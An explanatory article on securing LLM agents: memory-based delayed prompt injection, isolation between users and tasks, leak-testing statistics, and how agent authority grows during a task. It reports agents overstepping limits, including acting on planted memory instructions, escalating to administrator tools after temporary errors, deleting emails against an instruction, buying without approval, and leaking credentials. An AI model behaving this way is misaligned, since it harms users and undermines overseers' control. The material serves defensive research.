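Starting a new session didn't reliably stop the attacks. Li and colleagues took cases in which the agent had saved the content but the attack had failed, and sent another request in a fresh session. For Qwen3.5-Plus, this raised the total share of successful attacks from 41.0% to 85.6% for instructions saved in memory, but only from 27.2% to 28.6% for skills. A smaller test in OpenCode with real files, databases and web requests produced success rates of about 40% on two models, so the problem isn't limited to simulated tools.

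Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *After the Attacker Leaves*, an October study, measured the two steps separately:

P(success) = P(saved) × P(acted on | saved)

Their benchmark has 101 attack tasks in 12 everyday settings, such as banking and email. In 35 tasks the attack had to work immediately, in 30 it went through a list of jobs that the agent runs on a schedule, and in 36 it went through a memory file. After each attempt to plant something for later, the researchers started five fresh sessions with the same files. These are the results for the memory file, using Nanobot as the harness:

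| Model | Agent saved the content | Acted on it in the first later session | Acted on it in the fifth |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 8.3% | 8.3% | 8.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 22.2% | 16.7% | 16.7% |
| GLM-5 | 25.0% | 11.1% | 11.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47.2% | 30.6% | 36.1% |
| Qwen3-235B | 66.7% | 44.4% | 41.7% |

The percentages are shares of the 36 tasks, so GPT-5.4's 8.3% is three cases. Every model except GLM-5 acted at least once on 79% or more of what it had saved. GLM-5 more often asked the user to confirm before sending anything to an unfamiliar address.

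The absence of decay is not very surprising, because every later session received the same files and the same question, and the researchers set the models to minimise randomness. The question also always matched the topic of the saved content, so Xu and colleagues treat the memory rates as an upper bound. Nanobot probably raised the rates further, because it loads the memory file with a direction to "apply saved preferences automatically as standing instructions, no confirmation needed". Attacks through memory succeeded less often in another harness, Hermes, at 27.8% for Qwen3 (52.8% in Nanobot) and 5.6% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 (22.2% in Nanobot). Xu and colleagues attribute the drop to the models' own caution, since Hermes's filter matched none of the hostile files.

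### Telling the model to ignore earlier material

The easiest defence to add is an instruction to distrust or ignore what earlier tasks left behind. Xu and colleagues tried three versions: general principles about stored state, explicit permission to edit suspicious entries, and a marker around the stored files that labelled them untrusted. The marker reduced the success rate of delayed attacks from 66.7% to 48.5% for Qwen3 and from 16.7% to 3.0% for Claude, almost entirely because agents saved less of the hostile content. Once the content was in the file, the marker rarely changed what agents did with it, and no agent used its permission to edit or delete an entry. With the general principles, the success rate of attacks on Qwen3 through memory rose from 52.8% to 72.2%, though this is a difference of only seven cases.

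Cheng and Song (2026), in *When the Loop Closes*, offer a theoretical reason for expecting such instructions to leak. When a language model computes its next token, it gives each token i in its context a weight based on a relevance score sᵢ:

weightᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ)

An attention weight can't be zero for any finite score. An instruction to ignore Monday's material adds tokens to the sum but leaves the material there with a positive weight. Filtering the material out removes it from the sum.

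The formula doesn't show how often an instruction fails. A tiny weight may make no difference to the answer, and Cheng and Song acknowledge that models often follow such instructions well. They measured neither the weights nor the failure rate. Their evidence is a single case, in which the first author built a set of prompts for personal use and became heavily dependent on it within about two days, although the prompts told the model to keep intensely personal material out of its analytical work. Cheng and Song note that the first author's psychiatric diagnosis could explain some of the behaviour. A redesigned version that required a new conversation for each mode caused no similar trouble, but it also differed in other ways. The case illustrates the mechanism but can't support a general claim about deployed agents.

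*PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models as chat assistants, without tools or an attacker. It used deliberately difficult questions and counted a failure if any of three answers drew inappropriately on a memory from an unrelated part of the user's life. The median failure rate was 53%. A prompt to ignore memories unless strictly necessary reduced these failures, but also made the assistants neglect memories that would have helped.

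Enforcement outside the model doesn't have this weakness. *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026) compared three ways of applying the same record of a task's rules: a checklist, instructions at each turn, and a gate that refused actions breaking the rules. The first two worked better with more capable models. With the gate, the model's capability made little difference, and the results depended on whether the record was correct.

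### Fresh contexts over old files

Starting each task with a fresh context keeps conversations from earlier tasks out of the model's input. An agent can also get a fresh context within a task by starting a sub-agent, which *SmoothAgent* (2026) describes as working in a clean context with its own instructions and tools. *Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security* (2026) studied a framework in which a sub-agent receives only the text that the main agent writes for it. The framework enforces this separation, so it doesn't depend on the model following an instruction. However, the main agent can still include something in that text that the sub-agent shouldn't receive. A sub-agent that sees only a fragment of a harmful request may also be unable to recognise that the request is harmful.

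The results that sub-tasks return also need a limit. *HyMem* (2026), a system for long tasks, runs sub-tasks in separate contexts and lets only messages in a fixed format reach the planning context. Ana's agent could have a sub-agent read forty invoices and return only the supplier, date, amount and currency of each. A hostile instruction in an invoice could then reach the planning context only if the harness accepted free text as the supplier's name. A false amount would still fit the format, so the harness should check amounts against another record, such as the purchase orders.

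A second model call can also check the answer. *Persistent Semantic Entities in Tool-Augmented LLM Systems* reports that checking in a separate context reduced contamination by 20% to 79%. It also reports that contamination grew about threefold along chains of agents, so adding agents without checking what they pass on could increase contamination.

IsolateGPT, a research design presented at the NDSS security conference in 2025, isolates apps from one another. Each app runs with its own language model and memory, and a central hub handles requests between apps. This would keep the contents of a user's banking app from their travel app, but it wouldn't by itself separate two tasks the user gave to the same app.

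All these designs can fail if the next task trusts files left in a shared workspace. In July 2026, Help Net Security's *An AI agent can pass every safety check and still leak secrets* described tests by Elad Meged of Novee Security on coding agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. In workflows where several stages of OpenAI's Codex CLI shared a workspace, a later stage treated what an earlier one had written as trusted context. The sandbox protected a list of known paths, but the files that mattered could lie elsewhere. Meged advises checking trust again when a stage uses a file, because a decision that was safe earlier may no longer be safe at that point. The article is an interview with a researcher whose company sells security testing, so it shows that the weakness existed but not how common it is.

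*Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) similarly found that when sessions shared a sandbox, the agent in the later session treated material left by the earlier one as established fact, even when the researchers supplied a summary of how the material had got there.

### The case for wiping everything

If inherited state is so hard to handle, a company might delete all of it when a task ends. The argument has four premises:

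1. State left by one task can cause harm in a later one.
2. Nobody can reliably pick out the harmful items in advance.
3. A deleted item can't influence anything.
4. Supplying the useful items again costs less than the harm that deletion prevents.

The first premise is well supported. The second is convincing for free text, which even a model that reads every note may misjudge. It is much weaker for approvals and tokens, because the harness has a record of which task obtained them and can remove them with a simple rule.

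The third premise holds only if the deletion also reaches derived summaries and caches, a requirement that *PLACEMEM* (2026) extends to corrections. Even then, deletion can't recall an email that the agent has already sent.

The fourth premise is the hardest to defend. When Pulipaka and colleagues filtered memories strictly by similarity to the question, inappropriate use of them fell from 50% to zero, but failures to use helpful memories rose from 20% to 97%. A full wipe would remove the helpful memories too. Ana would have to say each time that she reports in euros, and might sometimes forget.

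Wiping an agent's memory between tasks also erases the user's corrections. If she teaches the agent on Monday that a credit note is not a payment, it can make the same mistake on Tuesday. There seem to be no good measurements of how often this happens or how much harm it does, so the objection to wiping rests mostly on common sense.

Even a strict rule against carry-over between tasks should allow for work that lasts several days, since a half-finished summary belongs to a task that isn't complete. But it is hard to know when a task has finished. A harness that wipes memory at the end of each session will destroy the user's unfinished work, while one that waits for the user to declare the task complete may keep everything for months. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) adds that forgotten information may already have shaped current plans and commitments. For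 example, if the agent has promised a supplier an answer by Friday, the promise still stands after the agent's notes are deleted.

A less drastic option is to hide old state instead of deleting it, as the company could do with Ben's budget summary. *What Should an Agent Forget?* (2026) describes an agent that keeps an archive of past observations and selects from it separately for each question. This suits invoices better than payment tokens, because the archive can still leak and the agent can select the wrong observations.

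### Source, purpose and expiry

The evidence favours treating different kinds of state differently. Temporary credentials, one-off approvals and scratch files should go when the task ends. Anything that stays should carry a record of where it came from, what it is for and when it stops being valid. Before each model call, the harness would admit an item m to a task t only if

now < expiry(m), t ∈ purposes(m) and source(m) is acceptable for this use.

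Ana's statement "I report in euros" might apply to all her expense work until she changes it. Her instruction "Leave out anything under €50" would apply only to Monday's summary and would never enter Tuesday's context. The agent might be allowed to use a supplier's new bank details, taken from an invoice, to draft a question to the supplier but not to make a payment. *Always-On Agents* (2026) generalises this last example, saying that the more directly an item can trigger an action, the stronger the evidence of its origin should be.

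The format proposed in *memorywire* (2026) defines memory records with optional fields for source, expiry and whether approval is required. Because these fields are optional, a harness that relies on them has to reject records that lack them. The format has no dedicated field for purpose, though a developer could record it in the free-form metadata.

The harness should fill in these fields itself wherever it can, because it can record whether a sentence came from Ana's message or from an invoice. A model writing its own notes may lose that distinction, as happened when Mao and colleagues' agents gave users' claims extra authority. *Always-On Agents* warns that the usual methods of merging memories also discard this information. A summary of Ana's message and the supplier's invoice should keep both sources, and the harness should treat it as no more trustworthy than the invoice.

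An expiry date alone isn't enough, because an item can become unsafe to reuse before it expires. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) notes that a token may still be valid after its task is complete, and a stored file may change while its label stays the same. For Ana's script, the harness can store a hash of the approved version with the approval. If the file has a different hash on Tuesday, Monday's approval no longer applies.

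## Testing whether isolation holds

A company can try to show from an agent's design that its users cannot affect one another. Ji and colleagues make this argument for SEAgent, a framework that decides which tool calls an agent may make. SEAgent records how information flows between users, agents, tools and databases in a graph called the System View, and checks the graph against security rules before each tool call. After every round of execution, it clears the graph and the agent's context. Anything a later round needs comes from SEMemory, a store of past requests and tool results labelled with their sources. A language model selects the relevant entries by number and cannot rewrite them.

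When several people use the agent, SEAgent keeps a separate state for each user u:

Sᵤ = (Cᵤ, Tᵤ, Rᵤ, Gᵤ, Mᵤ)

For a user u, Cᵤ is the context, Tᵤ the agent's tool calls and messages, Rᵤ its responses, Gᵤ the System View and Mᵤ the user's SEMemory. The model produces Tᵤ and Rᵤ from Cᵤ and Mᵤ, and SEAgent builds Gᵤ from Tᵤ and Mᵤ. If u is Ben, none of these comes from Ana, so Ji and colleagues conclude that the design guarantees non-interference.

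### Tools that users share

Ji and colleagues describe the model's output as deterministic, which it usually isn't, but the probabilistic form of non-interference allows for random answers.

A more serious gap concerns tools. In Ji and colleagues' formal model, an agent has two inputs, its context and the results that tools and databases return. The argument about users omits the second input, so it holds only if what a tool returns to Ben doesn't depend on Ana. Ji and colleagues assume that the tools come from a trusted developer kit, but a tool from a trusted kit can still mix up its users' data.

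Many deployments don't meet this condition. If the invoice tool uses one service account for everybody, that account can read every invoice, and only the tool's filter keeps Ana's invoices out of Ben's results. *Securing the Agent*, a 2026 conference paper, describes a similar weakness in shared document search, which ranks results by relevance, not authorisation. A shared internal service can also carry data between users, as ChatGPT's package store did. Even a shared request limit lets Ana interfere with Ben, because her heavy use can make his tool calls fail.

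Shared caches break other steps of the argument. A semantic cache may return an answer generated from Ana's context instead of Ben's, and Sᵤ doesn't include the time that a shared KV cache saves.

SEAgent blocked every attack in its benchmarks, but those attacks came through tool results, databases and other agents, so the guarantee of isolation between users is supported only by argument. That argument suggests testing every component that two users share but Sᵤ leaves out. tianpan.co's *The Privacy Boundary No One Tests* (2026), a practitioner's guide, recommends listing these components for each tool, including caches that a software framework added automatically and the monitoring system that stores prompts.

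### Six tests and their blind spots

| Test | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Plant a marked dummy record in Ana's account and look for it from Ben's | Text copied between accounts | Influence that leaves the marked text behind |
| Send Ana's identifiers with Ben's valid login | A missing ownership check | Leaks that need no identifier, such as a search without a filter |
| Run Ana's and Ben's sessions at the same time | Mix-ups that depend on timing | Rare coincidences that the test load doesn't produce |
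| Run Ben's task with and without Ana's activity | Any measured change in his result, even a silent one | Small effects hidden by the model's randomness |
| Compare delays for cached and uncached prompts | A cache shared between accounts | Differences that a busy server hides |
| Repeat requests after a deletion or a change of permissions | Old copies that remain readable | Copies that none of the requests reach |

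Security testers call the marked record a canary, and it contains a random string too long to occur by chance. tianpan.co suggests putting such strings in a document, a memory and a tool argument, then running Ben's agent through every plausible workflow and searching its answers, caches, logs and retrieved records for them. Using a different string in each place helps identify which store leaked. The record around the string should look like a real invoice, because a search by meaning is unlikely to return a random string on its own.

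Ben's agent may also use Ana's invoice without repeating the string. To catch this, tianpan.co recommends recording the identifier of every document the agent retrieves and checking that each document belongs to the tenant who made the request.

A clean result means little unless the test can detect a leak. The tester should first confirm that Ana's own agent can find the canary, since the system may never have saved it. The tester should then switch off the owner filter in a test copy and check that the canary appears in Ben's results.

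In the identifier test, Ben logs in normally but asks for Ana's session, handle, memory or file. *Memory tenancy and isolation*, the documentation for Lucenia's commercial memory service, specifies that a request claiming to come from another user or organisation receives error 403 ("forbidden"). A "not found" reply, like the one from the repaired Python toolkit, is also a pass. The tester should try to read, change and delete Ana's records, through both direct lookups and searches.

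tianpan.co recommends testing concurrent sessions by having two tenants ask overlapping questions in parallel. ChatGPT's 2023 fault depended on a cancelled request, so tests that ran one request at a time would have missed it. The test load should therefore include cancellations, timeouts and restarts, with canaries in both accounts.

In the timing test, the tester sends a new prompt from Ana's account and repeats it from Ben's, then compares the delay with that of a different new prompt of the same length, also sent from Ben's account. Every comparison needs new prompts, because Ben's own requests also fill the cache. The tester should check that the method can detect a repeated prompt within Ben's account. If it can't, finding no difference between the delays is no evidence that the two accounts' caches are separate.

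To test whether Ben loses access when he leaves the project, the tester has him ask for the office-move budget again afterwards. He asks in his old conversation and in a new session, rewords a question he asked before, and tries the summary's identifier. The tester repeats these requests after restoring a backup. The tester also checks that Ana can still get the budget, because otherwise a system that had deleted everything would pass.

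### Paired runs and random answers

A paired test applies the definition of isolation directly. The tester makes two copies of the system, lets Ana work in only one, then gives Ben the same task in both and compares the results. Yang and colleagues used this kind of comparison to trace errors to shared memories.

One pair of runs proves very little, because the answers may differ through the model's normal variation or match even though Ana's activity changed the odds. Suppose Ben's agent is right 90% of the time without Ana's activity and 85% of the time with it. By a standard calculation, the tester needs about 700 runs in each condition for an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the 5% significance level.

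The tester should restore the saved copy before each run so that earlier runs leave nothing behind. They should also alternate the two conditions so that a busy hour or a model update affects both. Minimising the model's randomness makes differences easier to detect, but the results may not apply to the settings Ben uses. The definition also covers everything Ana might do, and the test checks only the activities chosen for her.

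### What 300 clean trials can rule out

Tests for leaks often find none. Suppose each trial leaks with probability p, independently of the others. The chance of seeing no leak in n trials is then (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. After 300 clean trials, the leak rate could be as high as 1%, or 10,000 leaks in a million sessions. The true rate may be much lower or zero, but 300 trials aren't enough to establish that. The tester would need about three million clean trials to lower the bound to one leak in a million sessions.

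The formula assumes that the test detects every leak. If it detects only a fraction d of them, the bound rises to about 3/(nd). For example, if the canary shows up in only half of all leaks, a bound of 1% becomes 2%.

Independence is harder to achieve. Testers often reuse the same accounts and questions, all the trials may run on one quiet server, and an early trial may fill a cache that later ones use. A common correction for trials that come in groups of m is

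effective n = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

where ρ is the correlation between trials in the same group. If a tester asks ten questions 30 times each and ρ is 0.5, the 300 trials are worth about 19 independent ones, and the bound is roughly 15%.

Repeating a test is useful for faults that depend on chance events, such as a model's choice of words or the order in which two requests finish. It may add nothing when the software follows a fixed rule. If a server never checks who owns a file, one request with the wrong identifier reveals the fault. If it always checks, 300 identical requests only confirm that a single route is safe, and trying 300 different routes would be more informative.

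Monitoring can extend the tests to real traffic. AWS recommends alarms for attempts to retrieve memories from another namespace (a named division of the store), along with exercises that simulate memory poisoning. But it also lists using shared namespaces by default as a common problem. If Ana and Ben share a namespace, the alarm won't go off when Ben retrieves Ana's memories, because they aren't in another namespace.

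### PiSAs and information that only some colleagues may see

A canary test treats any crossing as a failure, but colleagues who share an agent often need some of each other's information. *PiSAs* (Gupta, Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for such teams, gives every piece of information two labels, one for whether it is appropriate to the task and one for which users may see it. A colleague's medical appointment, for example, may be visible to the personnel department but inappropriate for scheduling a meeting, which only requires knowing that the colleague is busy from ten to eleven.

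The benchmark has 265 scenarios across nine kinds of task, such as assigning software work, discharging hospital patients and approving drone flights. Fixed rules determine the correct decision, and the agents can always reach it without violating privacy. Each scenario mixes the facts that decide the case with three kinds of inappropriate information: private details attached to useful facts, distractors that look relevant, and personal facts unrelated to the task. None of the scenarios includes an attacker.

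Gupta and colleagues compared three layouts. In one, a single agent holds all the information and serves every user. In the other two, each user has an agent that begins with only that user's information, and the agents exchange messages either through a coordinator or directly. The table gives averages over eight models, without memory and with a strong instruction to protect privacy:

| Measure | Single agent | Through a coordinator | Direct messages |
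|---|---|---|---|
| Inappropriate information passed on | 36.8% | 26.4% | 19.0% |
| Restricted information that reached a wrong user | 100% | 15.3% | 16.3% |
| Necessary information gathered | 96.0% | 70.0% | 56.9% |
| Correct decisions | 71.9% | 48.9% | 53.4% |
| Runs with a violation or missing information | 100% | 91.0% | 90.7% |

The single agent's 100% for restricted information follows from the layout, since all users talk to one agent that holds all the information. The first two rows count an item as leaked if it leaked in any of three runs, so the rates for a single run would be lower. Leak rates also varied widely between tasks, which the averages don't show. When Claude Sonnet 5 worked through a coordinator, 54.6% of restricted items reached a wrong user in the software-assignment task, compared with 0.4% in the hospital task.

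Separate agents leaked less partly because they shared less information overall, including what the task needed. GPT-6 Astra with direct messages had the best result in the last row, but 79.6% of those runs still had a violation or missing information.

The memory experiments used GPT-5.6 Sol. Agents had no memory, private notes, a shared store that every agent could read and write, or both. In the direct-message layout, having both improved the gathering of necessary information by 14.2 to 24.9 percentage points, depending on how strongly the prompt stressed privacy. Under the strongest prompt, the rate of inappropriate information in messages fell from 9.9% to 6.4%, so a test of messages alone would have shown an improvement. But the agents were sending fewer messages because they could read the store. Across the prompts, the rate at which restricted information reached a wrong user rose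 from 14.9–28.0% to 35.6–50.0%.

Gupta and colleagues conclude that the models' own judgement is the bottleneck. As a single agent, GPT-5.6 Sol passed on only 0.2% of the unrelated personal facts, but 35.7% of the private details attached to useful facts and 42.9% of the distractors. It could recognise unrelated facts, but often failed to leave out private or irrelevant material that resembled what it needed. In the software-assignment task, violations fell substantially when the researchers marked what was private and supplied a version of each useful fact without the private detail, but this requires someone to have already judged what is private. Two filters that checked the single agent's output cut violations to about 6%, but also reduced the share of necessary information gathered from 97.0% to between 74.6% and 77.9%.

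The conclusion is more convincing for appropriateness than for visibility. Ordinary software can decide whether Ben may see a record if the record has an access list. PiSAs's shared memory had no such lists, so each agent had to judge what was safe to write there. A store that checked permissions on every read, as Rezazadeh and colleagues proposed, might have prevented many of the visibility violations, but an agent would still have had to judge whether Ana's medical appointment was relevant to her meeting.

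The labels in PiSAs are also somewhat stricter than people's judgements. Human reviewers disagreed with the labels about appropriateness on 81 of 599 items, and in 80 of those they would have allowed the information. Language models did the scoring and agreed with human judges on 88.7% of decisions. Each scenario contains one task and its memory ends with the run, so PiSAs doesn't measure whether information from one task turns up in a later one.

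### OWASP's verification standard

A company that wants a common checklist can use the *Artificial Intelligence Security Verification Standard (AISVS)* from OWASP, a community organisation that publishes software-security guidance. The current stable version, 1.0, has 191 requirements, each written so that a tester can verify it. Level 1 requirements apply to every AI system, level 2 adds requirements for systems that handle sensitive data or make consequential decisions, and level 3 adds defences against sophisticated attacks. OWASP says that most production systems should aim for at least level 2, and an expense agent that handles personal data would be one of them.

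The standard's most relevant requirements for isolation are spread across C5 on access control and identity, C8 on memory and vector databases, C9 on agents and their orchestration, and C10 on MCP. C4 covers infrastructure and deployment. OWASP advises citing a requirement with its version because the numbers can change. For example, requirement v1.0-C9.4.3 reads "Verify that agent identity credentials rotate on a defined schedule." Rotation limits how long a stolen credential remains useful, but a system that meets this requirement could still let Ben's agent use Ana's credential, so an isolation test has to check separately whether one user's agent can use another user's credential.

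An earlier draft of a different standard, the LLM Security Verification Standard 0.0.1, addressed separation between users directly. Under requirement 4.1 of its chapter *V4. Model Memory and Storage*, conversational memory must not mix up different users' prompts. Under requirement 4.2, long-term storage must prevent users from retrieving one another's data or inserting false records for one another. Both requirements apply at all three of the draft's levels. A canary in Ana's account tests whether Ben can retrieve her data. To test whether he can insert false records, the tester has Ben try to save a dummy preference under Ana's name, then checks whether her agent uses it.

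## When an agent's authority has grown during a task

An agent that passes every isolation test can still finish a task with more authority than it had at the start. If Ana's agent summarises invoices and then recovers a duplicate payment, nothing has leaked between users, but nobody permitted the recovery for that task. Whether a request exceeds the agent's authority depends on exactly which actions were permitted for the task.

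### Requests outside the grant

Authority can be written as a set of pairs, each joining an action to a resource. Let G be the set granted for the task. For a summary of forty invoices,

G = {(read, invoice 1), (read, invoice 2), …, (read, invoice 40)}

A requested pair r needs an escalation exactly when r ∉ G, whatever the agent's reasons for requesting it. The pair (recover, payment 12) is outside G because of its action, and (read, Ben's invoice) is outside G because of its resource.

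A server usually can't apply this test, because it receives a token and not G. Let T be everything the token permits. A `files:read` token may let an agent read every file in the finance department, which makes T much larger than G. A request inside T but outside G succeeds even though nobody decided that it should.

Late in a task, an agent may also use a permission it has held from the start. If Ana approved the correction when she asked for the summary, a payment request after an hour of reading may surprise her, but it is in G. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1674* may be an example. Katie Jacobs Stanton, founder of Moxxie Ventures, reported that Instinct, a personal AI assistant, had sent an innocuous email from her connected account without checking with her. If connecting the account had given Instinct permission to send mail, its authority hadn't grown. She expected it to ask first,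 but nothing required it to.

Other grants are too broad from the start. The Straits Times' *Not a-Muse-d! As Meta bets big on Muse AI agent*, a Reuters investigation, describes complaints by Meta employees about the company's own agent. Muse reminded one employee to answer her sister's message on Signal, an encrypted messaging service, though she did not recall giving it access to other apps. A colleague found that Muse had permission by default to read notifications on Android phones. Meta called the examples isolated incidents and said that Muse can access other apps only through permissions that users explicitly grant. If the colleague was right about the default, the mistake was to give Muse the notifications of every app, and requiring approval for each escalation would not have helped because Muse stayed within its permission.

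### Administrator tools after a temporary error

Many agents given broad authority use more of it than the task needs. In *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (June 2026), Yang, Bu and colleagues tested eleven models on 544 simulated tasks. Each task came with six tools, any of which could do the job alone. Three had modest permissions and three had stronger ones, such as administrator rights. Two language models and then human reviewers checked that each tool was sufficient.

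The researchers made the weaker tools return temporary errors unrelated to permissions, such as a failed connection. The agent had up to five turns to retry, switch tools or stop. A case counted as over-privileged if the agent used a stronger tool while it had a weaker one left to try.

Six of the eleven models did this in more than 30% of cases. Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, did it in 64.9%, while Claude 4.6 Sonnet, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 stayed below 10%. The rates also depended on what made the stronger tool risky:

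| Model | Needs administrator rights | Bypasses a safety check | Affects more people or resources than necessary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 83.5% | 87.1% | 37.4% |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 72.7% | 74.1% | 28.3% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 42.4% | 45.7% | 13.1% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 37.4% | 29.3% | 22.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 14.4% | 5.2% | 2.0% |
| Claude 4.6 Sonnet | 3.6% | 0.9% | 1.0% |

The errors had a large effect. GPT-5.2 went straight to a stronger tool in only five cases, but it switched to a stronger tool in 13 more after trying one weaker tool, and in another 35 after trying two. The last group is debatable, since an agent has some reason to try something different after two tools fail, but a dropped connection isn't evidence that a task needs administrator rights.

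Training a model to refuse harmful requests did not reliably reduce its use of over-privileged tools. On Qwen2.5-7B, one such method cut a score for harmful behaviour from 41.9% to 6.7%, but the rate of over-privileged tool use rose from 50.4% to 60.7%. Prompting agents to prefer less privileged tools and to retry before switching to more privileged ones helped, but less once tools began to fail. Training directly on tool choice worked better, reducing Qwen3-8B's rate of over-privileged tool use from 64.9% to 27.0%.

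Yang and colleagues call a move to a stronger tool "escalation". But the agents were authorised to use all six tools, so every request was in G, and the study measures how agents use a broad grant. Companies have newer models than those tested, and real tools are seldom so interchangeable, so the rates are a poor guide to any particular deployment. The result is still a good reason to leave administrator tools out of G unless the task needs them. If the agent then requests one after a failed connection, the harness can block the request because it is outside the grant.

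### Six ways past the grant

Authority can grow beyond G in at least six ways. The last column assumes a server that checks only whether a token is valid and carries the right scope.

| What changes | Example | Would the server detect it? |
|---|---|---|
| The token | The harness obtains payments:write | It refuses the old token, but accepts the new one whether or not anyone approved it |
| The tools | An administrator connects the agent to a payment service | Only if the new tool uses a token without the scope |
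| The resources under an old permission | Someone moves the payroll files into a folder that files:read covers | No, because the scope is the same |
| The agents involved | The expense agent asks a payments agent to recover the money | No, because the payments agent has a valid token |
| The credentials within reach | The agent finds a password in an email and logs in with it | No, because the login looks like its owner's |
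| The instruction | Ana withdraws part of her request, or the harness loses part of it | No, because the instruction never reaches the server |

Scope checks are good at stopping requests that exceed what an agent's current token permits. They do little in the other cases in the table, where the request comes with a credential that permits it.

Checks written for an agent's old resources can also miss new ones. In Mint's *Personal AI agents are great*, Annica Benning describes asking Instinct to find alternatives to a swimsuit she had returned. Instinct sent her a link to approve its choice, and she says the order went through although she never approved it. Her explanation is that Instinct asks for approval when it charges a credit card, and this purchase used store credit. If she is right, the check covered credit card spending, and nobody had considered store credit.

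The instructions an agent is following can change even when the user hasn't changed them. Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, asked OpenClaw to suggest which emails in her inbox to archive or delete, and to do nothing until she told it to. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports that OpenClaw deleted hundreds of them. By her account, the inbox was so large that the harness had to compress the conversation to make room, and her instruction was lost. She wasn't certain this was the whole explanation.

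For that task, G included reading the inbox but not deleting from it, while T included both throughout. The only record of the difference was a sentence in the context. Once that sentence was gone, neither the model nor the mail server had any record that deletion was off limits. The harness should therefore store G separately from the context and check each tool call against it, so that the limit still applies when the context changes.

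Otherwise the limit holds only if the model keeps to it, and relying on that is still unsafe with newer models. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, after internal tests in which the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope. This second-hand account of one unreleased model can't support a failure rate, but it shows that OpenAI considered the problem serious enough to hold back a release.

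### Codes and tokens within the agent's reach

When an agent can read credentials, it is hard to predict everything a grant will let it do. In September 2026 Business Insider reported that an Instinct agent had taken a login code from a user's mailbox. Services send these codes to confirm that the person logging in controls the mailbox. An agent with permission to read mail can pass that check, so (read, mailbox) can let it do (log in, some other service) even if nobody granted the second pair.

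To find everything an agent could reach in this way, one starts with G, adds every pair that the credentials readable under G would unlock, and repeats with the enlarged set until it stops growing. For a mailbox, the result can be very large. In Tom's Guide's *3 accounts you should think twice about letting an AI agent access*, Rishi Bhargava, a co-founder of Descope, says that an agent with access to someone's email could reset the passwords to their banking and shopping accounts. The added pairs are not part of G, and using any of them is an escalation. A company that grants access to a mailbox should nevertheless know what else the agent could reach through it.

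Help Net Security's *Descope Envoy brings AI agent authentication to consumer apps* (2026) says that when an agent signs in with a customer's password and one-time code, the login looks like an ordinary human one to the site, and the site's logs attribute it to the customer. The article announces a Descope product that gives agents their own way to sign in, so the company has an interest in describing the problem, but the technical point holds because a password and a code don't show who typed them.

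Coding agents often come across credentials. TechRadar's *'I leaked secrets'* gives the security company NordLayer's November 2026 account of two incidents that its monitoring product had found. An engineer asked a coding assistant to review some changes, and the project's instructions pointed it to a file containing the access token it needed. The file also held production passwords and credentials for an internal personnel system. In each of ten sessions over three weeks, the assistant read the whole file and sent its contents to an outside AI service. When it worked in a copy of the project without that file, it retrieved every environment variable on the computer, which exposed more passwords.

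An agent that can read a password may also use it. According to So and colleagues, agents often logged in with another person's credentials if a memory presented them as the user's own. Giving the assistant only the token it needed, instead of a whole file of tokens, would have kept the others out of its reach.

In NordLayer's other incident, an employee wanted an assistant to fetch pages from Confluence, the company's documentation system, but the approved MCP connection appeared to block access. The employee asked whether the assistant could use a new API token instead, and the assistant confirmed that the token worked.

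It matters that the employee suggested the workaround and the agent didn't go looking for one. The employee may well have been entitled to read those pages in a browser. But the company had apparently decided that the assistant should not get them through its official connection, and a user's permission to read a page does not automatically include permission to give it to an agent. If only the company could grant that permission, the employee's request changed what the assistant could do without properly authorising it, even though Confluence would have accepted the token as valid.

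### Ben's request and the company's authority

The same confusion over whose permission counts can arise without a stolen or borrowed credential. Suppose Ben, who isn't allowed to open Ana's invoices, asks the expense agent for all hotel bills from Lisbon. If the agent uses one service account for everybody, the invoice service checks only that account's permissions and returns Ana's bills along with Ben's.

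Programmers call this the confused deputy problem, a name that Norm Hardy gave it in 1988. The deputy is a program that acts for one party with authority it received from another. Here the agent acts for Ben with the company's authority, and the service never asks whether Ben could have made the request himself. Let A be what the agent's account may do and U what Ben may do. As with memories drawn from restricted files, both have to allow the request, so the grant for Ben's task should satisfy

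G ⊆ A ∩ U

The pair (read, Ana's invoice) is in A but not in U, so it can't be in G. The agent escalates when it makes the request, even if Ben meant no harm and didn't know whose bills would come back. To enforce this, the service or the harness needs the identity of the user each request is for.

Support agents are natural deputies because they have power over other people's accounts. According to *Whoops*, a blog post about Meta's AI customer support, hackers claimed they got access to Instagram accounts by asking the assistant for it. The claims coincided with takeovers of prominent accounts, including those of the Obama White House and Sephora. If the claims are true, the assistant had the authority to give accounts away and used it for people who had no right to them.

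Checking the user's own rights doesn't always prevent the problem. If an invoice contains a planted instruction to recover a payment, and Ana is allowed to recover payments, the pair is in both A and U even though she asked only for a summary. G therefore has to be smaller than A ∩ U whenever the task needs less than the user is allowed to do.

### The same grant, a different agent

The agent can also change while G stays fixed. Suppose Ana allows the agent to request refunds from suppliers over the next month. A week later, the company moves the agent to a cheaper model, or the agent saves a line from a supplier's email as a rule for itself. Ana's permission still applies, but the agent now behaves differently than it did when she gave permission.

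Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?*, a theoretical paper from July, ask when such a grant should survive. They count new instructions and memories as changes to the agent, and also consider changes in the conditions in which it works. They describe six overlapping kinds of change:

| Kind of change | Example for the expense agent | Typical response |
|---|---|---|
| Control | A new model, harness or saved rule | Reassess the agent, and continue only if the grant allows this kind of change |
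| Capability | A local calculator replaced by an online service | Work out again what the agent can affect |
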